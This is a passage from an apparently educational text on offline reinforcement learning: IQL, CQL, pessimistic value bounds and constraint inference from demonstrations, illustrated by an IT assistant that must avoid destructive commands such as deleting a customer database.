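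IQL then trains Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′), using ordinary squared error. This step averages over chance outcomes, while the expectile applies only to the choice of action. Without this separation, a risky command could get a high value just because it went well a few times.

IQL trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. The weight is e to the power b(Q − V), where b is a setting. With V = 7 and b = 1, checking gets a weight of about 20 and closing without checking gets about 0.05. The policy then checks in about 98% of sessions instead of 10%. Unseen actions get no weight because they never appear in the data. But the policy is still a network trained by imitation, so it can make the same mistakes as a clone in unfamiliar states.

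Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate IQL in a small maze with a reward of 10 at the goal. The dataset contains one optimal run and 99 runs of random moves. A simpler method that learns the average value of the recorded behaviour also avoids unseen actions. However, its value estimates fall too quickly with distance from the goal, and it produces a poor policy. IQL with τ = 0.95 learns values close to the true ones.

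### Where these methods stand

The table shows average D4RL scores that Kostrikov and colleagues reported in 2021. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 51.9 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Small mazes | 50.1 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Medium mazes | 0.0 | 6.8 | 70.6 |
| Large mazes | 0.0 | 0.1 | 43.6 |

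TD3+BC and IQL score almost the same on the walking and running tasks, where much of the data is already close to optimal. The data for the larger mazes contains few or no good complete runs, so the learner has to join pieces of poor ones, which IQL can do but TD3+BC mostly can't. However, IQL is sensitive to implementation details. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) lists five changes that each, on their own, cut IQL's total return by 14 to 17%. One of them is setting τ high, even though values close to 1 are better in theory.

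In 2025 and 2026 these methods are still common baselines and starting points. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes TD3+BC as a simple method that does well on a variety of tasks. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), on a newer kind of generative policy, includes IQL in its background and gives 0.7 as the typical τ. Overestimation also remains a problem. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) call it serious in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and report better D4RL results when they add a correction to TD3+BC and to a more recent method. The correction steers training towards actions for which two value networks give similar estimates, so it resembles the value penalties that many other researchers use.

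These scores are averages, and they measure only reward, so they don't show whether a policy causes harm while earning a good score. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten episodes with the average for each trained policy. Policies trained with live access were consistent, but every offline method they tested, including their own, had episodes far below its average. They suspect this happens because the policies meet states missing from the data, and they question whether such methods are ready for safety-critical uses.

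### What keeping to the data leaves open

All of these methods must judge whether an action is in the support, and a finite log can miss actions that administrators rarely take. When nearly every command is new in some detail, a learner has to judge by similarity, but similar commands can have very different effects. Deleting the folder /data/old frees some space, while deleting /data might remove the customer database. A generative model trained on many examples of the first command could easily propose the second. Learning which differences matter would require data on the consequences, which the log lacks. Fujimoto and colleagues saw BCQ become unstable on one task after small changes to its settings, and they suspect that its generative model had begun to propose actions unlike those in the data.

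Keeping to the data also rules out good actions that nobody has tried, such as switching to a better backup tool. Zhang and colleagues object more generally that policy constraints are too strict for a learner to reach the best policies.

Loosening the constraint would help, but it is hard to know how far to loosen it. Wu and colleagues tried 30 combinations of learning rate and constraint strength for each variant, and chose the best by running the policies in the simulator. They found that the learned values did not reliably predict which policies would do well. The company can't run candidate assistants on its live systems to see which ones delete something.

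Keeping to the data fails most seriously when the data contains harmful actions. In one of the 10,000 sessions, the administrator overwrote a week of orders and still got the full 10 points for the ticket. Suppose this was also the quickest fix on record, so it has the highest value. Support matching without a threshold lets the assistant do it every time. Frequency matching with the same KL limit of 0.1 allows it in about 2.3% of sessions, still more than 200 times as often as the administrators did it. IQL multiplies the recorded frequency by a weight, so a relative weight of 20 would bring it to about 0.2%.

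A threshold of one in 1,000 would exclude the overwrite, but also an excellent repair that only one expert knows and used once. Support matching is better when the rare actions in a log are the good ones, and frequency matching is safer when they are the harmful ones. If nobody has labelled the harm, the log doesn't show which case applies.

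## What do conservative value estimates add, and what do they guarantee?

Support constraints limit which actions a learner may choose. Under *pessimism*, the learner may choose any action but judges each one by a low estimate of its value, and the estimate is lower when there is less data on the action. An action that appears once in the log therefore gets a lower estimate than one that appears a thousand times with the same average result.

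### A lower bound for a single choice

Suppose an assistant makes a single choice and earns a reward between 0 and 1. In the log, action A averages 0.6 over 1,000 trials and action B averages 0.9 over 4. A learner that takes the highest average picks B, although four lucky trials could easily produce that figure. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how much luck can do. Over n independent trials, the observed average differs from the true one by more than b with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nb²). Setting this probability to 5% gives

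b = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n

which is 0.04 for A and 0.68 for B. The *lower confidence bound* is the average minus b, so it is about 0.56 for A and 0.22 for B, and a pessimistic learner picks A. B would overtake A if it still averaged 0.9 after 16 trials. An action with no trials has no average at all, so the learner gives it 0, the lowest possible value.

Suppose each action's true average lies within that action's margin b of its observed average. The action this rule chooses is then worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as any other action's lower bound. Each other action's lower bound is at most 2b below its true value, so the learner loses at most 2b compared with that action, where b is that action's margin. The loss is at most 0.09 compared with A and at most 1.36 compared with B. The bound for B guarantees nothing, because values range only from 0 to 1.

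Choosing the action with the highest average has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that for every log size of 500 records or more, there is a two-action problem in which this rule loses almost 0.3 on average. In these problems, the worse action has few records, and sometimes a lucky result makes it look better.

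### Pessimism over several steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to sessions of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their *pessimistic value iteration* starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it computes

Q(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s,a)

where Γ is a penalty for uncertainty. It keeps the result between 0 and the most that the remaining steps could earn, picks the action with the highest result in each state, and passes that result back as the state's value. The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the two estimates, for all states, actions and steps at once, with high probability. If it is, then

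lost value ≤ 2 × the sum over all steps of E*[Γ(s,a)]

where E* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would meet.

This bound does not depend on the learned policy's path. Jin and colleagues show why by splitting the lost value into two main parts. One comes from overestimates along the learned policy's path, which are likely because the learner favors actions with high estimates. Subtracting Γ removes these overestimates. The other part comes from underestimates along the best policy's path, which are at most 2Γ at each step.

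Suppose the best policy handles a ticket in five steps, and the log covers each step well enough that its penalty is 0.04. The learner then falls short of the best policy by at most 0.4 out of a possible 5. The penalty for deleting the customer database could be as large as the scale allows without changing this limit, because the best policy never deletes it.

Earlier guarantees were much less useful for avoiding harm. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, they required *all-policy coverage*, meaning data on whatever any candidate policy might do. The company would have needed a log with enough deleted databases to estimate the harm deletion does. Pessimism requires only *single-policy coverage*, meaning good data on one good policy, and the learned policy is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover well.

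Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage with C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would take an action in some state and how often that action appears in that state in the data. C* is 1 if an expert produced the data. If the best policy always checks its work and the administrators check in 10% of sessions, C* is 10, and the learner needs roughly ten times as many records for the same guarantee. If the best action never appears, C* is infinite. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. The learner may still find a decent policy among those the data cover.

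These results are easiest to trust when the learner can count how often each action was tried. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues assume that every action has a list of known features and that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Under this assumption, no method has a better worst case than theirs, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The penalty depends on how well the recorded actions cover an action's features, so even an action that nobody took can get a small penalty. Suppose the features record only that a command drops a table and how much space it frees. Dropping the customer table then resembles hundreds of harmless drops of scratch tables, so its penalty is close to zero. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the damage isn't a linear function of those features, but a developer may not notice. Steier warns that using linear guarantees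 with the features of an arbitrary deep network can give misleading confidence.

### When copying does better

Imitation can make better use of good data than lower bounds do. Rashidinejad and colleagues compare lower bounds with the simplest form of imitation, which picks the most common action in the log. Suppose again that there is a single choice, and that the best action makes up two thirds of the log, so that C* is 1.5. With 100 records, their bound on imitation's loss is about 0.003, while their bound on the loss from using lower bounds is of the order of √(1.5/100), or 0.12, before constants and logarithms. As the log grows, the bound for imitation also shrinks exponentially, while the bound for the lower-bound method shrinks only as the inverse square root of the log's size.

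The advantage disappears when the best action makes up less than half of the log, because the most common action may then be a bad one. No single penalty size is ideal in both cases. With a very large penalty, which outweighs any difference in average reward, the learner picks the action with the most records. With no penalty, it picks the one with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that lower bounds can't reach the best possible rate at both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6 unless the designer knows which case applies. With two or more kinds of situation, the designer doesn't need to know this, and lower bounds come within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate for every C*.

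A pricing simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows a similar pattern with practical algorithms. Each method learned to price a retailer's perishable stock from the same log. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded prices, earned 96.8% of the optimum, which suggests that those prices were already good. Conservative Q-learning earned 92.6%, BCQ 92.0% and a version of IQL 91.8%. These three methods earned less than copying, but far more than a value learner with no protection against extrapolation error, which earned 24.7%. Conservative methods probably wouldn't beat copying on routine tickets either at a company with careful administrators.

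### Conservative Q-learning

When nearly every state is new, a learner can't count trials. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the caution into training instead. Their method, *conservative Q-learning* or CQL, produces *conservative value estimates* by minimising

α × [average of ln Σ exp Q(s,a) − average Q of recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s,a) − target)²

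The sum runs over all actions in a state, whether or not they appear in the data. Its logarithm is close to the highest value in the state, so minimising it pushes values down, the highest ones most. The second term pushes up the values of recorded actions. The squared error is the ordinary training loss, which pulls the value of each recorded action towards its Bellman target, the right-hand side of the backup. The setting α controls how conservative the estimates are.

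In the ticket where the disk now has room, checking the result is worth 10 and makes up 10% of the data, closing the ticket unchecked is worth 4 and makes up 90%, and deleting the database never appears. Suppose the network has the first two values right but puts deletion at 12. One gradient step with α = 1 and a step size of 1 changes each action's value by the action's share of the data minus its *softmax share*, which is its exp Q divided by the sum of exp Q over all three actions. The squared error adds nothing to this first step because the values of both recorded actions already match their targets.

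| Action | Value before | Softmax share | Share of data | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the result | 10 | 0.119 | 0.1 | 9.98 |
| Close unchecked | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.9 | 4.90 |
| Delete the database | 12 | 0.881 | 0 | 11.12 |

The estimated value of deletion drops below that of checking after four such steps. It keeps falling because no data pull it back up, though each drop is smaller than the last. Its final value depends on α and the length of training, not on how much harm deletion would do.

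The estimates for recorded actions change too. If training continues until the loss is at its minimum, the estimate for checking settles at about 4.98 and the estimate for closing unchecked at about 4.56, so a true gap of 6 shrinks to 0.4. Checking is pushed down because it is rare in the data. With α = 5, it ends at about 3.5, below the 4.7 for closing unchecked, so the learner chooses the worse action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the usual range for a fixed α, although what counts as large depends on the scale of the rewards. Some implementations adjust α automatically.

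### What the theorem covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is at most its true value, with high probability. The policy should then perform at least as well on average as estimated. They also prove that the policy earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy, minus a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

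The bound applies to the policy's average over its actions, not to each action. In the example with α = 1, a policy that follows the softmax shares checks about 60% of the time. CQL estimates its value at 4.8, below the true value of 7.6, so the bound holds. But the estimate for closing unchecked is 4.56, above the true value of 4. Dropping the term that raises the estimates for recorded actions would give a lower bound for every action, but it would make the estimates even lower.

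For the customer database, a more serious gap is that the derivation assumes some data on every action in every recorded state, and there is none on deletion. The penalty still pushes deletion's value down, as the example shows, but the theorem doesn't establish a bound for it. The theorem also doesn't cover states missing from the data, which the assistant may well reach once it is running. The basic proof assumes that each value is stored separately, and Kumar and colleagues extend it to neural networks only under a theory that approximates how networks train. Finally, the bound concerns expected reward. If the company tracks harm separately from reward, the loss doesn't include it.

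In practice, CQL did much better than earlier methods on some data. On a log that mixed expert and random behaviour from a walking robot, it scored 91, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 2.7. Kumar and colleagues checked CQL's value estimates on three tasks, and in all three the estimates were below the policies' actual returns. BEAR and methods that took the lowest value from several networks tended to overestimate.

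### Less caution, or better aimed

The shrinking gap between checking and not checking is a known problem in larger systems. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested CQL with a range of penalties on a simulated task with two cubes. Moderately increasing the penalty made unseen actions less likely, but the penalty that kept the policy closest to the data did not lead to the best decisions. The paper attributes this to a very strong penalty lowering values broadly and compressing the differences between them.

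*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces the need for a strong penalty by changing the target. An ordinary Bellman target uses one recorded step and then relies on the estimated value of the learned policy's next action, which may not appear in the data. The paper's target uses up to five consecutive recorded steps. The values then approach those of a mixture of the behaviour policy, with weight λ, and the learned policy, with weight 1 − λ. Unseen actions have less influence on this target, so a small penalty weight α is enough.

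Over 15 D4RL datasets for walking and running robots, Kim and Oh's method scored a total of 1,252, against 1,010 for CQL and 1,013 for the much simpler TD3+BC. In the mazes it scored 398, against 304 for CQL and 378 for IQL. Its results also varied less with α than CQL's, which varied sharply. This robustness may matter more to the company than the higher scores, because the company can't tune α on its live systems. But the method's target depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour, and Kim and Oh acknowledge that results may get worse on low-quality data.

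Another group of methods adds the caution to a learned model of the environment. Two examples are MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) and MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020). Both train several models to predict what happens after each action, then train the policy in the resulting simulation. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward, and the penalty grows with the models' uncertainty. MOReL marks a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions for it differ too much, and ends a simulated session with a low reward when it reaches an unknown pair. Both methods thus let the policy try actions near the data and penalise it where the predictions become unreliable.

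The strength of the penalty is again hard to choose. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weight of 5 did clearly worse than weights of 0.5 and 1 on two running tasks, but the weight made little difference on a third task.

*Ensembles* apply the same idea to values. A learner trains several value networks on the same data and lowers an estimate where they disagree. In *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Iwaki and Osogami (2026) do this for the whole range of possible returns instead of just the average. They argue that the extremes need more caution because few data points fall there. They use ten networks and lower the estimate for each part of the range by half of the networks' disagreement about it. On a simulated inventory task, this beat a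 method with a uniform penalty, on average and in the worst tenth of outcomes.

The worst tenth of outcomes is more relevant to safety than the average. But the networks can only learn bad outcomes that resemble something in the log, and they can all be wrong at the same time.

### The same penalty for harmless and catastrophic actions

None of these penalties measures harm. The log is the same whether the untried clean-up command is useful or disastrous, so the count of trials, the softmax share and the disagreement between networks are also the same. The learner therefore gives the command the same low value in either case. Estimating harm separately and assuming the worst doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because every unseen action then gets the maximum estimate.

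The reason the assistant avoids deletion matters when it reaches a state the log doesn't cover. Suppose the archive storage is full, which never happened in the log. The assistant could wait, call an administrator or delete the customer database. With no data on these actions in this state, an exact pessimistic learner gives all three the same value and has no basis for choosing among them. A neural network would probably give them slightly different values, but the differences would come from extrapolation. A learner that had learned that deletion is harmful would still avoid it in this state.

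More data on safe behaviour doesn't help either, because it raises the lower bounds on the values of recorded actions but leaves the bound for deletion unchanged. If a recorded action was harmful but earned full reward, more records of it make the learner more confident in the wrong value.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate good unseen actions from bad ones. Its method uses generative models to detect unfamiliar actions and predict what each would lead to, then suppresses those with poor predicted results and encourages those with promising ones. It outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks, especially where the recorded behaviour was mediocre. This addresses the right problem, and it can work where unseen actions lead to familiar situations, as when a robot finds a shorter route to a place it knows. But the predictions come from the same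 log, which lacks these actions, and a wrong prediction can do more harm than a uniform penalty would, because the method may encourage a harmful action.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the dominance of conservatism to the assumption that developers will deploy the learned policy without further training. A policy that kept learning after deployment could avoid actions the data doesn't cover at first, then try them later to learn their value. This would be reasonable for using an untried backup tool, but not for deleting the database.

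### How low the default has to be

Pessimism protects against an unseen action only if the learner values that action below another one available to it. In pessimistic value iteration, the lowest value estimate is 0, which is the worst possible value only because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If rewards are negative, the same limit can lead the learner to value an unseen action above the actions in the data.

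Suppose the database server is failing, and the log has 300 examples of each of the administrators' two responses. Taking the shop offline for repairs averages −20, and switching to yesterday's backup averages −35. If the code gives unseen actions a value of 0, they all rank above both responses. Deleting the database then ties for the highest value only because the log has no examples of it.

Setting the default to the worst average in the log, −35, doesn't solve this, because the learner compares lower bounds, which can be much lower than averages. If rewards can range from −1,000 to 10, Hoeffding's margin for 300 trials is 1,010 × 1.36/√300, or about 79. The lower bound for taking the shop offline is therefore about −99, so the learner still chooses the unseen action at −35. With a default of −1,000, it makes the right choice.

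Shifting all the rewards by a constant can cause the same mistake. The algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues gives an untried action an average of 0 and the same penalty as an action with one trial. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the untried action can never score higher than a tried one. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which action is best, but the untried action then scores higher than any action that was tried once and earned less than the maximum reward.

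CQL is less exposed to this because its penalty doesn't change when all the values in a state shift by the same amount. The penalty lowers the value of an unseen action relative to those of the recorded actions, even if all the recorded actions are bad. How far the value falls still depends on α, the length of training, and whether the network can lower it without also lowering the values of similar recorded actions.

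A method with an explicit default needs a number at least as low as the value of the worst possible outcome. Someone has to supply that number from outside the company's log, because the worst outcome never happened there. Setting one number for every command missing from the log is far easier than listing all the harmful ones, but it gives the harmless ones the same low value.

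## What can be inferred from what a skilled demonstrator avoided?

Some commands that never appear in the log, such as deleting the customer database to free disk space, would have made the administrators' work much easier. *Constraint inference* uses such omissions to work out what is forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2024) defines the task as inferring, from expert agents' demonstrations, the implicit constraints they follow. The learner also needs some idea of what the demonstrators wanted, or it can't tell which actions they had a reason to take.

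### How absence becomes evidence

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a demonstrator who is good at the task but not perfect. Let ξ be a *trajectory*, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions in one session, and let R(ξ) be its total reward. If nothing is forbidden, the demonstrator produces ξ with probability

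P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. A constraint C rules out every trajectory that contains a forbidden state or action. The demonstrator then chooses among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before, and Z shrinks to Z(C), the sum over allowed trajectories only.

Take N independent demonstrations, none of which breaks C. Their joint probability is the product of their exp(R) terms, divided by Zᴺ without the ban and by Z(C)ᴺ with it. The rewards cancel in the ratio:

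likelihood with the ban / likelihood without it = (Z / Z(C))ᴺ = (1 / (1 − p))ᴺ

Here p is the share of probability that the ban removes, which is how often an unconstrained demonstrator would have done the forbidden thing. If any demonstration breaks C, the likelihood with the ban is zero, so the best-supported constraint is the one that removes the most probability without contradicting any demonstration. This is the size principle again, but with each option weighted by how attractive it is.

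Suppose an administrator can fix a full disk in three ways. Archiving logs and compressing reports each have a reward of 1, and deleting the customer database has a reward of 1.29 because it is quicker. An unconstrained administrator would delete the database in exp(1.29) / (exp(1.29) + 2 exp(1)), or 40%, of sessions. Seeing no deletions in 10 demonstrations is therefore (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, times as likely if deletion is banned as if it is allowed. A learner that gave the ban a 1% chance beforehand would now give it 63%.

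Reformatting the backup drive, unlike deletion, takes hours and does nothing for the ticket, so it earns −5.2. An unconstrained administrator would do it about 0.1% of the time. Its absence from 10 demonstrations therefore favours a ban by only (1/0.999)¹⁰, or about 1.01 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 3,000 demonstrations. Absence is informative only about actions that would have tempted the demonstrator, so 10 demonstrations provide almost no evidence of a ban on reformatting, even though it could be just as harmful as deleting the database.

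This is less of a problem while the assistant handles the same tickets for the same reward, because it has no more reason than the administrators to reformat the backup drive. It becomes a problem when someone asks the assistant to free space on it.

### Building up a list of bans

A learner that may ban any set of state-action pairs always gets the highest likelihood by banning everything it hasn't seen, which makes it as strict as a support constraint. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding small bans one at a time, each on a single state, action or feature of the environment:

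1. Given the bans so far, compute the share of sessions in which the demonstrator would be expected to meet each candidate at least once.
2. Set aside every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Ban the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Stop when the next ban would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by less than a chosen threshold.

The shares change after every ban because the banned option's probability moves to the remaining options. An administrator who can't delete the customer database might be tempted to delete the order archive instead, so the absence of that action becomes evidence that it is forbidden too. The greedy procedure isn't always optimal, but its bans always cover at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would cover.

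The reduction in KL divergence is −ln(1 − p), which does not depend on the number of demonstrations. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their examples, a ban has to remove at least 9.5% of the probability. A ban on deleting the database passes this test after a single demonstration, when the evidence for it is only 1.7 to 1, while a ban on reformatting the backup drive fails even after a million demonstrations. More demonstrations help mainly by showing that a suspect action is allowed, and in the experiments the proportion of false bans fell as demonstrations were added.

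In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm recovered most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a forbidden diagonal move that led away from the goal, which hardly any demonstrator would have made anyway. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from how people crossed the same floor when it was empty. The algorithm correctly placed bans inside the obstacle, but it also placed three where there was nothing to avoid.

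### Why one task produces too many bans

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) sets up constraint inference as a game between two players. One trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other picks the constraint that this policy violates most relative to the expert. They respond to each other over many rounds.

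With a single task, the second player tends to forbid too much. Policies usually keep some randomness during training, so they have a small chance of visiting every state they can reach. The constraint that best separates such a policy from the expert forbids every state the expert didn't visit. An assistant that learned only from full-disk tickets would conclude that it must never open the mail settings.

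Kim and colleagues use demonstrations from several tasks, each with its own reward but all under the same constraint. For example, administrators open the mail settings when a ticket is about email, which rules out a ban on opening them. They don't delete the customer database for any ticket, so a ban on deleting it remains consistent with the demonstrations.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The ten tasks had different combinations of start and goal. The constraint learned from a single task included walls that didn't exist, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards didn't work either. When one constraint had to fit all ten tasks at once, the method approximately recovered the real maze, and its policies matched the experts in both reward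 and violations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts this multi-task approach to learn functions that keep a controller within safe states.

Ten tasks are far fewer than the theory requires for certainty. To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be one who could have gotten more reward by breaking the rule. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that means 10,000 policies. They consider this too ambitious and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, the learned policies do nearly as well as the experts in reward and safety, averaged over tasks, and the number of tasks needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. An average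 is a weak guarantee for the company, because deletion may be tempting in only one ticket out of thousands.

### Finding the forbidden step

A trajectory that earns more reward than a skilled demonstrator's probably breaks a rule somewhere, but most of its steps may be harmless. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats this as a known classification problem in which some examples are labelled positive and the rest have no label. States in the demonstrations are labelled positive, meaning allowed, while states in the higher-reward trajectories are left unlabelled.

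The method trains a policy to find such trajectories and measures how far each unlabelled state lies from the nearest demonstrated ones. States beyond a set distance count as forbidden. A neural network then learns to separate these from the demonstrated states, and the policy trains again under the new constraint. In a robot-arm task that required inferring a user's preferred speed limits from 30 demonstrations, the resulting policy broke those limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for an earlier maximum-likelihood method.

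The learned constraints can be much too broad. In a task where the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the policy broke the true constraint in under 1% of steps, but only about 48% of the space marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. The user also has to choose the distance threshold. A threshold of zero bans nearly everything that the demonstrations didn't visit. Peng and Billard describe the threshold as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. For an 18-dimensional running robot, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden.

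Their policy also has to try out its shortcuts, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on the company's servers. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning a model of the environment from safe demonstrations alone. They add noise to the expert's recorded actions, use the model to predict the results, and treat alternatives that would have earned more reward as evidence of what is forbidden. This inference is sound if the expert is optimal and the predictions are correct, because an optimal expert would have chosen any permitted alternative that earned more.

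In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 71% of their combined area. An earlier method reached 43%, even though it also had data from policies that might break the rules. A planner that used the learned constraints broke the true ones in 4 to 9% of steps, compared with 14 to 21% for the earlier method. A planner that knew the true constraints broke them in up to 6% of steps, because the robot cut across corners.

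Zhang and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well the model predicts results outside the demonstrations. Adding noise to actions works for a robot's joints, where a slightly stronger push is a sensible alternative, but shell commands have no obvious equivalent. A model trained on the company's logs would also have to predict that deleting the database frees space before it could be used to infer that the administrators had avoided doing so.

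### When people mark the bad sessions

People can often recognise a bad session without being able to say which step was wrong or how to score it. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a small set of trajectories that people have marked as non-preferred, such as drives that run red lights, and a large set of unmarked trajectories that do the task well but vary in safety. Neither set has rewards or costs for individual steps.

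The method learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair and adds up the discounted costs over a trajectory. Training pushes the total for a marked trajectory above the total for an unmarked one. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model gives an 88% probability that the marked trajectory is worse. A second training term makes the internal representations of nearby steps in a trajectory similar. The policy then imitates the unmarked trajectories while avoiding actions with a high predicted long-term cost.

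On six simulated tasks, the policies were nearly 2.8 times safer than those of the best alternative tested. Safety declined as the number of marked trajectories fell from 50 to 5, although the method still did better than the others. It can learn which behaviour is typical of bad sessions even if some unmarked sessions are bad too. But it needs marked examples of that behaviour, and the company has no session in which somebody deletes the customer database.

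Marked data can also show how bad a violation is, which the absence of violations can't. Ten sessions without a shortcut give the same 165 to 1 whether the shortcut would annoy a colleague or ruin the company. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have people sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and state roughly how far apart the groups are. In one of their test environments, entering one zone carries a penalty of 10 and entering another carries a penalty of 100. They report that their method infers differences in severity more accurately than earlier methods. The method also needs demonstrations in which somebody enters the zones.

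### How much the conclusion depends on the demonstrators

The 165 to 1 ratio for the ban on deletion assumes a particular level of skill. Scobee and Sastry's full model multiplies every reward by a parameter β, which describes how closely the demonstrator pursues reward and was set to 1 in that calculation. If the administrators choose at random (β = 0), the same 10 sessions give about 58 to 1. With β = 10, an unconstrained administrator would delete the database in 90% of sessions, and the ratio rises to roughly 10 billion to 1. A learner that overestimates the administrators' skill will therefore be far too confident in its bans on tempting actions.

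The administrators also have to know that the shortcut exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole team has never heard of it. Without a ban, the probability of 10 sessions with no shortcut is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.105, so the ratio drops from 165 to 9.5. More sessions from the same team can never raise it above 10. Sessions from independent demonstrators are much stronger evidence. If the 10 sessions come from 10 unrelated people, each with a 10% chance of not knowing about the shortcut, the ratio is about 87 and keeps growing as more people are added.

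Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that people like flashy packaging and paying more. In a simulated grid with lava, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which were poor. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so the preferences it inferred were badly wrong. In randomised tests, the typical mistake did no harm because the robot's best plan stayed the same, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

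A wrong reward causes similar mistakes. If administrators avoid a backup tool because it is slow, and the learner's reward leaves out speed, the learner will conclude that the tool is forbidden. This makes little difference on the original tickets, where avoiding the tool is right anyway. But the learner would still avoid the tool on a night when nobody is waiting, when it may be the best choice.

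Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) argue in *How To Not Drive* that the reward for driving is simple enough to write down, because smoothness and progress are easy to score, but that the rules depend on context. They used recordings of real highway traffic and gave each driver a separate reward. A motion planner looked for the best path under the current constraints, and the method marked parts of that path as forbidden if they looked unlike human driving. With the learned constraints, collisions and departures from the road were below 1%.

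The learner must also be able to express the right ban. Suppose it considers only bans on whole commands, such as "never use DROP TABLE". The demonstrator's harmless uses of that command on scratch tables rule this ban out. The learner can consider the right ban, "never use DROP TABLE on the customer table", only if someone has included the command's target among the features.

Scobee and Sastry's method is equally strict about mistakes in the data. If an administrator overwrites a week of orders in one session out of 10,000, the method can't infer a rule against overwriting orders, however tempting it was in the other 9,999. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this so that a learner could also recognise rules that people generally follow but sometimes break.

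### Text written by many people

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review language model alignment as a problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. Constraints are harder to infer from text, because writers have different goals and rarely state them.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tackles a small version of this problem. One simulated expert prefers to walk on grass and another on rocks, and neither can cross water. From 20 unlabelled walks, the method estimates which expert produced each walk, what each expert prefers, and which tiles are off limits to both. It correctly marked the water as off limits, but it also marked ordinary tiles that neither expert had any reason to visit. Modelling two kinds of expert instead of one raised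 a standard score for identifying the forbidden tiles only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.91.

The method requires knowing in advance how many kinds of expert there are, and it assumes that all of them obey the same absolute rules. Web text meets neither condition. Some people insult others or publish instructions for making weapons, so rules that must fit every document can't forbid these things.

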